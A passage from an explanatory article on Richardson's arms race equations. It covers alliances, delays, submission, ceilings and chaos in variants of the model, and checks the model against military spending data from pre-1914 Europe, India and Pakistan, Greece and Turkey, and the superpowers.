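A negative coefficient can also describe free-riding, in which a country arms less because its ally arms more. Let f be the size of this reaction. If two allies are otherwise alike and react equally to their common enemy, the gap between them obeys:

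d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (f − a)(x₁ − x₂)

If f is less than a, the allies end up sharing the burden of arming equally. If f is greater than a, the gap between their arms widens until the ally that began with slightly more does all the arming and the other disarms.

Beckmann and colleagues use the same numbers as before, 0.05 for fatigue and 0.1 for the size of each reaction, so f is greater than a. They mistakenly report that the levels spiral outwards in a "vortex". Their matrix is symmetric, meaning that each party reacts to another exactly as the other reacts to it, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, so the levels cannot spiral. The eigenvalues are 0.05, 0.05 and −0.25. The two positive ones correspond to the gap between the allies and the race between the alliance and its enemy, which both grow without oscillating.

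All these versions give each party a single level of arms or hostility. This suits a navy, which a country can use against any rival, but is less suitable for hostility, since a government may hate one neighbour and like another. Beckmann and colleagues therefore also tried a model in which each party has a separate level of hostility towards every other party and responds to changes in the hostility it receives. They simulated three parties with random coefficients, and in a typical run of 100 trials, 13 settled. Since they drew most of the coefficients from between −1 and 1, this figure depends more on their choice of range than on any real conflict.

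### Alliances and neutrality

Richardson described an alliance more simply, as a group of nations whose reaction coefficients toward one another fall to zero. This alone can stop a runaway race. If two of the three mild powers in the earlier table become allies, all three budgets settle, at £114 million for each ally and £157 million for the outsider. One can then treat the allies as one side in a two-sided race, but the bloc's reaction coefficient is 0.6, twice that of each member, because both allies respond to every pound the outsider spends. For the same reason, a coefficient estimated for NATO as a whole need not describe any of its members.

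In *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, the control theorist Šiljak (1976) proved that weakening or removing any set of reactions leaves a stable arms race stable. Neither an alliance nor a declaration of neutrality can therefore destabilise it. Šiljak calls this property connective stability. He borrowed the mathematics from economists' work on linked markets, in which a higher price for one good raises demand for its substitutes.

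The proof uses a weighted total of all the countries' arms. In a stable race without negative reactions, one can always choose positive weights so that an extra pound of any country's arms pulls this total down, because the country's own fatigue takes away more than the other countries' reactions add. Weakening a reaction reduces what the others add but not what fatigue takes away, so the total still falls.

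If no country has a negative grievance, an alliance can't raise any country's equilibrium level either. For example, three powers with k = 0.2, a = 0.5 and a grievance of £10 million settle at £100 million each. If two of them ally, they settle at £41 million each and the outsider at £53 million. If instead one power becomes neutral, so that it ignores the others and they ignore it, it settles at £20 million and the others at £33 million each.

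Šiljak extended part of this to a nonlinear model in which countries respond to relative strength, as Caspary had proposed. Doubling every arsenal leaves the rates of change unchanged, so the model determines the proportions between arsenals but not their overall size. Šiljak had to assume that an equilibrium exists for each pattern of alliances, and he could no longer show that alliances lower arms levels.

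Even in the linear model, the result assumes that outsiders don't react more strongly to an alliance than they did to its members, and Šiljak acknowledges that they might. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022), a study of friendly and hostile ties between states, notes that states usually form alliances with a potential foe in mind, and such a foe has good reason to be alarmed. In the example with k = 0.2, a runaway would occur only if the outsider's reaction to each ally rose above 0.625, more than three times its original value. For the three mild powers, a rise from 0.3 to 0.42 is enough.

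The result also fails if some reactions are negative. When the peacekeeper in the earlier example has a fatigue coefficient of 0.06, the conflict slowly settles. If the peacekeeper then becomes neutral, the two rivals react only to each other, and their hostility grows at 5 per cent per year. Free-riding can also make the result fail. If f exceeds a in an alliance, the gap between its members grows, even if the race was stable before they allied.

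## Delayed, bounded and submissive reactions

So far, each side has responded to its rival immediately and in proportion to the rival's arms, however large. Real governments get their information late, can expand their forces only so fast, and may give way to a neighbour they can't match. Some of these limits stop a runaway arms race, but delay does not, and it can destabilise two powers whose arms would otherwise have settled at steady levels.

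### When the whole response is late

Suppose each government's decisions take τ years to show up in its level of arms. The change in each level today then depends on both levels τ years ago:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

Here y(t − τ) means B's level τ years before time t. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, was perhaps the first to put such a lag into Richardson's equations. The lag leaves the equilibrium where it was. But Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, proved that a pair with ab greater than kl now settles only if τ is less than:

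π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl)

The mild powers of the earlier sections have fatigue coefficients of 0.5 and reaction coefficients of 0.3. The term in square brackets is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and ab − kl is 0.16, so the threshold is 0.4π/0.64, or about 1.96 years.

This number follows from the gap d between the two budgets. Without a lag, the gap closes at a rate of 0.8 per year. With a lag, it obeys dd/dt = −0.8d(t − τ). At the threshold the gap should oscillate with constant amplitude, as d = cos ωt does. Substituting this into the equation gives −ω sin ωt = −0.8 cos(ωt − ωτ), which holds if ω is 0.8 and ωτ is π/2, because a cosine delayed by a quarter-turn is a sine. So τ is π/2 divided by 0.8, which is again 1.96 years, and a full oscillation takes four times as long, or 7.9 years. Both sides keep correcting the gap for about two years after it has closed, so they overshoot,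 much as they do when they set budgets only every three years.

Hill's conditions amount to three quarter-turns instead of one, which puts the threshold for this pair at 5.9 years. This is an error: shifting a cosine by either amount gives a sine, but three quarter-turns gives the wrong sign. By Hill's figure, the pair would be safe with a lag of three years, but at that lag the gap actually swings back and forth about every eleven years and triples with each full swing.

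In general, the threshold lag is π/2 divided by the decay rate of the faster mode, so the mode that settles quickest without a lag is the first to become unstable with one. Doubling both fatigue coefficients to 1 makes the mild pair settle sooner if it reacts at once, but lowers its threshold to 1.2 years. With the original coefficients, the total decays at a rate of only 0.2 and tolerates a lag of up to 7.9 years. If the lag is between the lead's threshold and the total's, combined spending settles at £100 million while the lead changes hands in ever wider swings, and an observer who followed only the total would think the rivalry was calming down.

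Faria and Martynyuk also showed that stability never returns at longer lags. In the linear equations, the swings widen until they would take the budgets below zero. With some nonlinear terms, the swings can instead settle into a regular cycle, which they call a "soft" race. With other nonlinear terms, no such cycle forms, and a large enough disturbance can keep arms levels from returning to equilibrium even when the lag is slightly below the threshold.

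### When only the reaction is late

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides want it. This depends on an assumption that is easy to miss: fatigue is late too. If each side feels the burden of its own arms at once, the first equation becomes:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax + g

The mild pair now settles whatever the lag. Suppose that for the past τ years neither budget has been more than £10 million from equilibrium. If A's budget reaches that distance, the reaction pushes it outward by at most 0.3 × 10 = £3 million per year, while fatigue pulls it back by 0.5 × 10 = £5 million, and the same holds for B. So both budgets stay within £10 million of equilibrium. Since the outward push never exceeds £3 million per year, which fatigue balances at a distance of £6 million, both drift to within about £6 million. Repeating the argument narrows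 the band to £3.6 million, £2.2 million and so on down to zero. The lag affects only how long each stage takes. For a pair with equal coefficients, the proof holds whenever k < a, and for unequal coefficients ab > kl is again enough at any lag.

A two-year lag of this kind slows the mild pair, so the total's distance from equilibrium takes 5.8 years to halve instead of 3.5.

Which version is realistic depends on the source of the delay. Faria and Martynyuk name intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory construction. With slow intelligence, a government has outdated information about its rival but still knows its own budget, so this delay alone can't make a stable pair unstable. But if A orders ships on the basis of today's fleets and the new ships arrive four years later, both terms are delayed, as in Hill's equations. A navy can avoid the problem by counting the ships it has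 already ordered as part of its own level. The dangerous delay is therefore between ordering weapons and counting them, which governments can partly control.

Neither kind of delay stops a runaway. If the strong pair, with reaction coefficients of 0.6, responds two years late in both terms, its total still grows by 8.4 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent without the delay.

A lag can also be spread out. Varma, in *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, replaced the constant grievance with a fading memory of the rival's past arms, in which recent years count for more than distant ones. If A's memory is m, then:

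dx/dt = ky − ax + k₁m

dm/dt = c(y − m)

The constant c is the speed of forgetting, and k₁ is the strength of A's reaction to what it remembers. A eventually forgives a rival that disarms and stays disarmed, which cannot happen with Richardson's fixed grievance. Varma stresses that memory makes the levels oscillate, but in his worked example the oscillation shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original size before completing one cycle. Memory delays only the reaction to the rival, so the levels settle under the same condition as in Richardson's model, with k + k₁ in place of k and the corresponding sum for B.

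### Submission

Richardson had a different correction in mind when he wrote to *Nature* in 1951. There had been three great arms races, he noted. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. Three cases are too few for statistics, so Richardson looked at motives instead. Governments build arms in peacetime partly to overawe their enemies, so a theory should allow for enemies who are in fact overawed. He had published equations with such a motive in 1939. They keep the reaction, fatigue and grievance constants and add two positive measures of "submissiveness", σ for A and ρ for B. The simplest way to write the idea, and the form usually credited to him, is:

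dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − ax + g

dy/dt = lx[1 − ρ(x − y)] − by + h

The bracketed term weakens a side's reaction as that side falls behind in arms. If ρ is 0.01 per £ million and B is £50 million behind, B reacts half as strongly as it would to an equally armed opponent. At £100 million behind, B doesn't react at all, and beyond that A's arms make B disarm. This response is automatic, unlike that of a government that deliberately decides it has been deterred.

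When both sides have the same coefficients, the equations for the total and the gap become:

d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h − kσ(x − y)²

d(x − y)/dt = [kσ(x + y) − (k + a)](x − y) + g − h

The gap between the two sides always closes in the linear model, but here, with equal grievances, it closes only while their total is below (k + a)/(kσ). Above that, the side that is slightly behind falls further behind, and the widening gap reduces the total through the squared term.

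Submissiveness can end a race without fighting. In the strong pair with goodwill, where k = l = 0.6 and g = h = −10, the linear race grows without limit if the total starts above £200 million. In this example, both submissiveness coefficients are 0.01, and A starts at £115 million and B at £105 million.

| Years | A (£ million) | B (£ million) | Each side without submission (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
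| 0 | 115 | 105 | 115 and 105 |
| 5 | 125 | 94 | 116 |
| 10 | 100 | 57 | 127 |
| 20 | 17 | 17 | 174 |

The race goes on for three years, until the total peaks at about £223 million. B has begun to give way by then. After eight years the total is below £200 million. Goodwill and fatigue continue to reduce it, and both sides reach zero after about 22 years. A weaker reaction from B is enough to end the race, and the reaction never reverses because the gap stays at or below about £50 million.

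This outcome requires one side to be ahead. If both sides start at exactly £110 million, neither is ever behind and both keep arming forever. Any small difference eventually breaks the deadlock, but the more even the race, the longer it lasts and the higher spending climbs. The outcome also requires goodwill. If each side instead has grievances of £10 million, the equations have an equilibrium at £132 million for the stronger side and £52 million for the weaker, but the budgets oscillate around it in widening swings of about nine years each. Eventually the weaker side's budget reaches zero. The stronger side, with nothing to react to, cuts its own budget, and once that falls below about £115 million the weaker side starts to arm again. Submission, like disarmament, is therefore not permanent while grievances remain.

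Oddly, the formula also makes A react more strongly to a weaker rival than to an equal one, because when A is ahead, y − x is negative and the bracket in A's equation exceeds 1. Some victorious powers do behave like this, but it isn't what submissiveness means. Capping the bracket at 1 would bring the total down sooner.

### Ceilings on reaction and on hostility

In a runaway the reaction term keeps pace with the rival's arms and outgrows fatigue. Putting a ceiling on the reaction removes the runaway completely. Beckmann and colleagues reach such a ceiling by way of probability. They picture a conflict as many small encounters, in each of which A either escalates by a fixed step s or backs down by the same step. The chance p(y) that A escalates follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as B's level rises. With X₀ as A's base level, the average over many encounters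 gives:

dx/dt = a(X₀ − x) + s[2p(y) − 1]

The equation contains no randomness because it uses the average in place of individual encounters. Its reaction term stays between −s and s whatever B does, while fatigue keeps growing as A's level rises, so A can't stay more than s/a above its base. With a base of 10, a fatigue coefficient (a) of 0.2 and a step (s) of 0.5, both levels end up between 7.5 and 12.5.

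Even with a ceiling, two rivals can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose the curve passes one half at a level of 10, and let κ measure its steepness. Near that point a side's reaction coefficient is in effect sκ/2, which exceeds the fatigue coefficient if κ is above 0.8. With κ = 2, two rivals who are both slightly above 10 start to run away, as in the linear model, but stop just short of 12.5. Two who are slightly below 10 calm down to just above 7.5. The same pair therefore has a tense equilibrium and a quiet one, and a single incident may determine which it reaches. Smith notes that nonlinear equations may have several equilibria, and cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that arms control may then be able to move a system from a high equilibrium to a low one. In Richardson's linear model, a stable pair always returns to the same levels after a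 treaty unless the treaty changes the coefficients or grievances.

A ceiling on hostility has much less effect. In *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025) let the grievances vary with time and with both sides' arms, but assume they never exceed a fixed limit. They trace hostility to the media's influence on public opinion and argue that civil society or international organisations should control the limit. Faria and Martynyuk make the same assumption and warn that unlimited propaganda leads inevitably to exponential growth and war.

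The equations don't support that warning. If the mild pair's hostility has no upper limit and rises by £0.1 million per year for every £1 million of the rival's arms, the reaction coefficient only increases from 0.3 to 0.4, and the pair still settles. The strong pair's budgets grow without limit even with its grievance fixed at £10 million, because limiting g doesn't limit the term ky. A limit on grievances is useful for a pair that is already stable. If neither mild power's grievance ever exceeds £10 million, neither budget can settle above £50 million, however much the grievances fluctuate.

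Martynyuk and colleagues also let the reaction and fatigue coefficients change over time, in which case the ordinary stability condition no longer guarantees stability. Suppose both fatigue coefficients are 0.5, and the two powers take turns being nervous. In odd years k is 1.1 and l is 0.1, and in even years the values are swapped. The product kl is always 0.11, well below ab at 0.25, so the pair would settle if either year's coefficients lasted. Alternating them produces a runaway at about 8 per cent a year, because each side, when nervous, reacts to the arms that the other built in its own nervous year. Martynyuk and colleagues therefore require ab to be at least (k + l)² at all times, which guarantees that without hostility neither side's arms can run away. This condition is stricter than necessary. The mild pair fails it, and a quarter of (k + l)² would be enough for their argument.

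Another way to rule out a runaway is to measure something that can't grow without limit. *Nonlinear economic growth dynamics in the context of a military arms race* (Metz and Viorel, 2020) defines the two levels as shares of a fixed total of security, so both stay between 0 and 1 and one country's gain is the other's loss. The race can still be ruinous, because it shrinks both economies. In an example where one country's technology is 20 per cent more productive, its capital per worker would settle at 1.3 times its rival's if neither had to arm. With the race, the ratio is 2.2, because the less secure country spends more of its output on arms and loses about two-thirds of its capital, while the leader loses just under half.

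### Reacting to growth

In the variant by Beckmann and colleagues, the two sides add p and q per unit of each other's growth, and the runaway disappears only if pq is less than 1. The mild powers would then settle at £20 million each, the level each would choose without a rival, instead of £50 million. Mutual fear would affect only the path to that level.

If pq is greater than 1, two sides above their base levels both keep arming, and two sides below them both disarm. With a fatigue coefficient of 0.5 on each side, the distance from the base grows at 2.5 per year when p = q = 1.2 but at 50 per year when p = q = 1.01. A milder overreaction shouldn't produce a faster race. It does here because the equations require each side to respond to the other's response at the same instant. These successive responses add up to a finite amount only if pq is less than 1, so above 1 the formula no longer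 describes anything a government could do.

### Chaos

A system is chaotic if it follows a fixed rule with no randomness, never settles or repeats, and magnifies tiny differences in its starting point until forecasts are useless. Richardson's linear equations can't be chaotic, and neither can any other smooth pair of equations for dx/dt and dy/dt with fixed constants and no delay, because the paths they trace in the plane can't cross, which rules out chaos. A chaotic arms race model therefore needs something extra, such as a third quantity or yearly steps combined with a nonlinear reaction.

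In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed a simple nonlinear model that is predictable for some values of its constants and chaotic for others. He took the change from predictable to chaotic behavior to represent the outbreak of war. In a basic rule of this type, each side's level next year is ry(1 − y), where y is its rival's level this year as a fraction of the most the rival could afford. The reaction rises until y reaches one half and then falls, so a very well-armed rival provokes less arming than a moderately armed one. If r is 2.8, both sides settle at 0.64. If r is 3.8, they never settle. Suppose both sides start at 0.300 in one arms race and at 0.301 in another. The levels in the two races stay within 0.03 of each other for twelve years, but by the sixteenth year they are 0.22 and 0.44.

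The levels in this example always stay between 0 and 1, so arms don't grow without limit, but prediction fails. To conclude that this leads to war, one has to assume that governments are likely to fight when they can't foresee each other's arms. That assumption is plausible in a crisis, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Later models added more political detail. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, argued that simple nonlinear models could help explain how nations build up arms. Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998) describes a model by Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono of Chuo University in Tokyo, who adapted Richardson's equations to include enmity, which promotes arming; deterrence, which restrains it; and a large difference in arms, which can push a state into irrational action. Slow responses made the outcome more chaotic. The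 American Institute of Physics news bulletin *update.403 (fwd)* (1998) reports that chaos was especially likely when the two economies were very unequal, as with the United States and Iraq.

Feichtinger, Behrens and Prskawetz (1997), in *Complex dynamics and control of arms race*, came close to the opposite result. They also found chaos in a yearly Richardson-type model with nonlinear, unequal reactions, but only if neither nation had the advantage in both arms and the ability to keep paying for them. The two results aren't strictly incompatible, because a poor country may start with more weapons than a rich one. Still, for a rich, heavily armed power facing a poor, weak one, Feichtinger and colleagues rule out complicated behaviour, while Tomochi and Kono's model makes it more likely. Whether a modelled arms race is chaotic evidently depends on the modeller's choice of nonlinear terms.

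None of these models has much empirical support, though data could in principle decide between them. Faber et al. (1995), in *Chaos theory and social science*, point out that both Saperstein and Grossmann and Mayer-Kress left open how closely their models match real arms races. Tomochi and Kono thought that their model predicted events better than Richardson's, and Physics World mentions Serbia as a small, isolated country that took dangerous risks. But Serbia is only one case, and many other theories would also predict that an isolated government would take risks. The models are hard to test because chaos and random disturbances look alike in a short series. Richardson had five yearly budgets for the race before 1914, and a forty-year rivalry would give only forty.

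These models can also be used without forecasting. *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* (1994) treats unpredictability itself as a sign of crisis instability. It compares model worlds to see, for example, whether two great powers are more stable than several, or whether autocracies are more prone to war than democracies. These comparisons don't need accurate budget figures, but they still rely on Saperstein's assumption that chaos in the equations corresponds to war between states.

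## Tests against military spending and the outbreak of war

Richardson thought five yearly budgets were enough to test his linear equations, though they are too few to distinguish chaos from chance. He published the test in 1938, using a survey of world armaments spending by the economist Per Jacobsson, and returned to it in *Arms and Insecurity*. The test compares two of the alliances that went to war in 1914, one between France and Russia and the other between Germany and Austria-Hungary.

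### Four points on a line

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reprints the four defence budgets. The table adds the total for each alliance.

| Year (budgets in £ million) | France | Russia | France and Russia together | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Germany and Austria-Hungary together | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 115.3 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 83.9 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 119.4 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 |
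| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 127.8 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 87.1 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 145.0 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 93.7 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 166.7 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 122.3 | 289.0 |

Five budgets per side can't pin down six separate constants, so Richardson simplified. The alliances were of similar size, and he gave them the same reaction coefficient k and the same fatigue coefficient a. He measured each level as defence spending minus exports to the other side, and treated the exports as constant. If T is the combined defence spending of all four countries, adding the two equations gives:

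dT/dt = (k − a)(T − T₀)

The threshold T₀ equals the two sides' combined exports to each other minus (g + h)/(k − a). If the model is right, plotting the yearly rise in T against T gives a straight line with slope k − a that crosses the horizontal axis at T₀. Five budgets give four yearly rises, and Richardson plotted each rise against the average of the budgets before and after it.

| Average total (£ million) | Actual rise (£ million) | Rise on the best-fitting line (£ million) |
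|---|---|---|
| 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 209.85 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 263.85 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

The slope is about 0.73 per year and the line meets the axis near £195 million. Richardson called this a "marvelously good fit". Four governments with different constitutions and worries had set these budgets, yet no point lies more than £0.8 million from the line. A line drawn through the first three points alone would have given a forecast of about £290 million for the 1913 total, and the actual figure was £289 million.

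Because the slope is positive, k exceeds a, so the equilibrium is unstable. Richardson interpreted the threshold as the defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. In 1909 the alliances spent £199 million, about 2 per cent more, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I". At 0.73 per year, the excess over the threshold doubles in under a year. Extending the line backwards therefore puts the excess at only about £1 million in 1907, and Richardson concluded that Europe had been in balance in 1907 and 1908. He thought Europe might have avoided the war if the race had been slightly weaker. The threshold is weak support for these conclusions because it lies below every budget in the table and depends on exports staying constant, whereas trade between the two alliances was growing.

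### What adding the alliances together hides

Richardson's equations are about each side's reaction to the other, but the plot contains only the sum of the two sides. The slope gives k − a and nothing else. A slope of 0.73 fits strong reactions with some fatigue, such as k = 0.93 and a = 0.2. It fits equally well if k is zero and each alliance's spending feeds on itself:

dx/dt = 0.73(x − x₀)

dy/dt = 0.73(y − y₀)

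Here x and y are the two alliances' budgets, and x₀ and y₀ add up to £195 million. Neither equation includes the rival's budget, but their sum is exactly Richardson's line. As Smith points out, exponential growth may come from a military-industrial complex within each country, or from two countries responding to a third. This is observational equivalence, in which different causes predict the same data. Yearly increases in German and Austro-Hungarian spending also lie close to a straight line when plotted against those two countries' own spending alone.

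The gap between the two alliances' spending provides information that their total does not. The following calculation is not Richardson's, and it rests on only four yearly changes. France and Russia together outspent Germany and Austria-Hungary by £31.4 million in 1909, then by 34.0, 40.7, 51.3 and 44.4 million in the next four years. In the symmetric model, the gap moves towards a fixed value at the rate k + a. Since k − a is 0.73 and the fatigue coefficient a can't be negative, k + a is at least 0.73, so each yearly change in the gap should be less than half the one before.

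| Change in the gap (£ million) | 1909–10 | 1910–11 | 1911–12 | 1912–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | +2.6 | +6.7 | +10.6 | −6.9 |
| Most that the symmetric reaction model allows after the first change | +2.6 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Each side growing by itself at 0.73 per year | +2.6 | +5.4 | +11.2 | +23.2 |

The changes grow for three years and then reverse. Given the first change, the gap could not have exceeded about £36 million under the symmetric model, but it reached £51 million. Self-driven growth fits the first three changes closely but misses the fourth by £30 million.

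Unequal coefficients would allow a growing gap, because the runaway mode then contains some of the gap as well as the total. But with constant positive coefficients, the yearly changes in the gap are the sum of two exponentials, which cannot rise twice and then turn negative as the actual changes did. Germany's budget jumped by 40 per cent in 1913, and a one-off shock like that could explain the reversal. The figures are inconsistent with the exact symmetric equations, but with only four changes and one large shock, they can't rule out that the alliances reacted to each other in some looser way.

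Drawing on archives, the historian Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, compares three explanations of the pre-war buildup: new technology, domestic politics, and action and reaction. He finds action and reaction the most applicable, but calls it a "descriptive metaphor" because it doesn't explain how a spiral starts. In his account, a run of good harvests after 1909 filled the Russian treasury and paid for rearmament. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster, which alarmed Germany and Austria-Hungary. The First Balkan War of 1912 then strengthened Serbia, and Germany passed the army law of 1913, funded by a one-off wealth tax. France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three.

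This sequence supports Richardson's idea of mutual reaction more strongly than his graph does. But it differs from his equations because the governments reacted to crises, mobilisation speeds and forecasts of the balance in 1917, none of which appears in a defence budget. Stevenson describes the land race as mainly a contest for trained men and readiness. The alliances also did not behave as single actors. Austria-Hungary and Italy, though allies, armed against each other from 1904 to 1911, and Germany spent much of its money on a naval race with Britain, which is missing from Richardson's table.

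### From equations to estimates

Later researchers had longer series of spending data and could estimate each side's equation separately. In the simplest yearly form, the change in side A's spending depends on both sides' spending in the previous year, a constant and a random error. Researchers treat a positive and statistically significant coefficient on B's spending as evidence that A reacts to B. To estimate the equation, they have to make several choices that Richardson's theory leaves open, and each can change the result.

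Timing makes the equations hard to test against military spending. A one-year lag suits a government that reads its rival's budget and responds in its own next one, but it would miss a response that takes five years to design and build. Adding more lags could catch it, but each lag uses up data, and forty years of annual budgets provide only forty observations. A country's own spending last year is also a very strong predictor of its spending this year, as Smith notes, so there is often little variation left for the rival's spending to explain.

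Researchers must also decide what to measure. If two economies grow and their defence budgets keep pace, a race that is visible in money disappears when spending is measured as a share of national income. Taking logarithms of spending measures A's response to B in percentages rather than pounds, which matters if one country is five times as large as the other. If x in Richardson's equations is the number of ships, spending on new ships resembles dx/dt more than x, and a navy can keep growing while its budget falls. Researchers who use spending for x are therefore testing a different equation from those who count ships or warheads.

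Exchange rates can create or hide a change in spending. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives China's official budget as 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025 and 1.91 trillion for 2026, a rise of about 7 per cent. In dollars, it reports a rise from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion, or 13 per cent. An analyst looking for an American response to Chinese arming would have to decide which of these increases the US government saw.

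Trending data cause a subtler problem. Two series that both drift upwards will usually appear related even if neither affects the other, which statisticians call a spurious regression. One remedy is to study only the yearly changes, but that discards any long-run link between the levels. The other is to test for cointegration, which means that some fixed combination of the two series stays stable even though each series wanders. Cointegration is evidence of a long-run link, but it doesn't show which series affects the other, and a third factor may be driving both.

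Finally, two governments may react to each other within the same year, and an ordinary regression then mixes the two reactions together. Researchers try to separate them with instruments, which are variables that change one government's spending and affect the other's only through that change. The Russian harvests in Stevenson's account come close to meeting this condition, because a good harvest gave Germany no reason to arm except the Russian army it paid for.

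Because of these choices, Smith concludes, a failed test may mean that Richardson was wrong, or only that the researcher picked the wrong lag or exchange rate. A determined researcher can also keep trying combinations until one confirms what he already believed. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2024) warn that missing values and measurement error in the data also threaten the validity of existing findings. They assembled a new dataset of military spending in response.

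### India and Pakistan

The best evidence for Richardson's equations comes from India and Pakistan. According to Smith, their military spending in constant dollars showed a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. A nuclear deterrent might reduce the need to match a rival's conventional weapons, which would lower the reaction coefficients. But this is a single case, and the break could have other causes, including India's growing economy and its rivalry with China.

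Even before the break, researchers disagreed. Sheikh and Aslam (2015), in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?*, review the earlier estimates:

| Researchers | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hollist | 1949–73 | Negative reaction coefficients |
| Deger and Sen | 1960–85 | Pakistan reacts to India, but India does not react to Pakistan |
| Oren | 1947–90 | Each side spends more when the other is more belligerent, but less when the other spends more |
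| Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith | 1962–96 | Positive reactions on both sides |

Oren's result suggests that in an apparent arms race, both states may be responding to hostility rather than to each other's budgets. If a rival's aggressive behaviour drives spending, a regression that omits this behaviour may attribute its effect to the rival's budget.

Sheikh and Aslam made their own estimates of how India and Pakistan responded to each other's military spending in 1972–2010, and the results changed sign with the method. In an ordinary regression, Pakistan cut its budget by $0.17 million when India added $1 million in a year, and India cut its budget by $0.94 million when Pakistan added $1 million. With the generalised method of moments, which uses instrumental variables, the cuts became increases of $0.45 million by Pakistan and $2.21 million by India. Sheikh and Aslam prefer the second method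 because it allows for reactions within the same year, and they conclude that an arms race exists.

Their two equations turn out to be one equation written twice. With P and I for last year's spending in Pakistan and India, in millions of dollars, and ΔP and ΔI for this year's changes, the estimate for Pakistan is:

ΔP = 217 − 0.197P + 0.452ΔI + 0.031I

Solving this for ΔI means dividing everything by 0.452, which gives:

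ΔI = −480 + 0.435P + 2.21ΔP − 0.069I

This matches every coefficient in the estimate for India. India's large reaction of 2.21 is 1 divided by Pakistan's 0.452. The same algebra explains a result that puzzled Sheikh and Aslam, who found a positive grievance for Pakistan and a negative one for India, which seemed to mean that only Pakistan disliked the other. The data contain a single relationship between the two budgets, and nothing in the model moves one country's spending independently of the other's, so the method could not distinguish Pakistan's reaction from India's.

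They also estimated a simpler version that leaves out same-year reactions. Pakistan's reaction coefficient is 0.019 and its fatigue coefficient is 0.142, while India's are 0.126 and 0.005. Taken at face value, these values make kl larger than ab, so spending grows without limit at 1 per cent per year. However, neither reaction coefficient differs significantly from zero, and if either is zero, spending settles at a stable level. The estimates, based on forty years of data, therefore don't establish which side of Richardson's threshold the two countries are on.

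Between the 1990s and the 2000s, India's average real military spending rose by 52 per cent, while Pakistan's fell by 13 per cent. If Pakistan was still reacting to India, a stronger influence was pushing its own spending down.

### Greece and Turkey, and the superpowers

Studies disagree about whether Greece and Turkey have had an arms race, although the two countries ought to be a good test. They are neighbours with old territorial disputes, they came close to war in 1987 and 1996, and both publish budgets to NATO standards. Karamanis and Kechrinioti (2023), in *The Greek-Turkish rivalry*, list six earlier studies that found an arms race, three that partly found one and six that found none. Researchers also disagree about when it took place, with one review putting its end in the late 1980s and another study finding a race from 2000 to 2014.

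Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' military spending was linked in the long run, but "not of Richardson arms race type". The adjustment was in the share of national income that each spent relative to the other. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, replaced smooth reactions with a model in which each country switches between a high and a low military share. This suits budgets that jump, for example when a government buys a fleet of aircraft. The data were consistent with each country choosing independently of the other.

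Karamanis and Kechrinioti used four measures of arming for 1960–2020 and found that an unexpected rise in one country's spending had no effect on the other's. Their method combines the data with a prior assumption that each country's spending follows its own past and that the rival's coefficient is close to zero. They gave this assumption a heavy weight to stop their model from fitting noise in a short series. That is a sensible precaution in forecasting, but here it favours the answer they reached. They also tried other weights, but about sixty yearly observations can offset the assumption only to a limited extent.

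A lack of reaction between Greece and Turkey would not be very surprising. Turkey also borders Syria, Iraq and Iran and has fought Kurdish insurgents, so much of its budget has little to do with Greece, and both countries are in NATO. The common test is whether the rival's past spending improves a forecast made from a country's own past spending. This test can miss a reaction, because in Richardson's yearly equations a side's own last two budgets already contain much of the information about its rival.

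*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) reports that results are ambiguous even for the United States and the Soviet Union, seemingly the clearest case of an arms race, and depend heavily on how researchers specify the equations. The Soviet government published no credible defence budget, so Western researchers relied on intelligence estimates. The two powers also competed in the accuracy and range of their missiles, which total spending and warhead counts don't measure.

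Dunne and colleagues then tested many countries at once, using data for 1988–2003 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's database of 136 countries. When they assumed the same coefficients for every country, spending by a country's rivals had a small and insignificant effect. Spending by its whole "security web", meaning all the neighbours and regional powers that affect its security, had a strong positive effect. Governments may be matching their neighbours' equipment whether or not it threatens them. If so, they do react to each other's spending, as Richardson's equations assume, but fear of an enemy is not the main cause.

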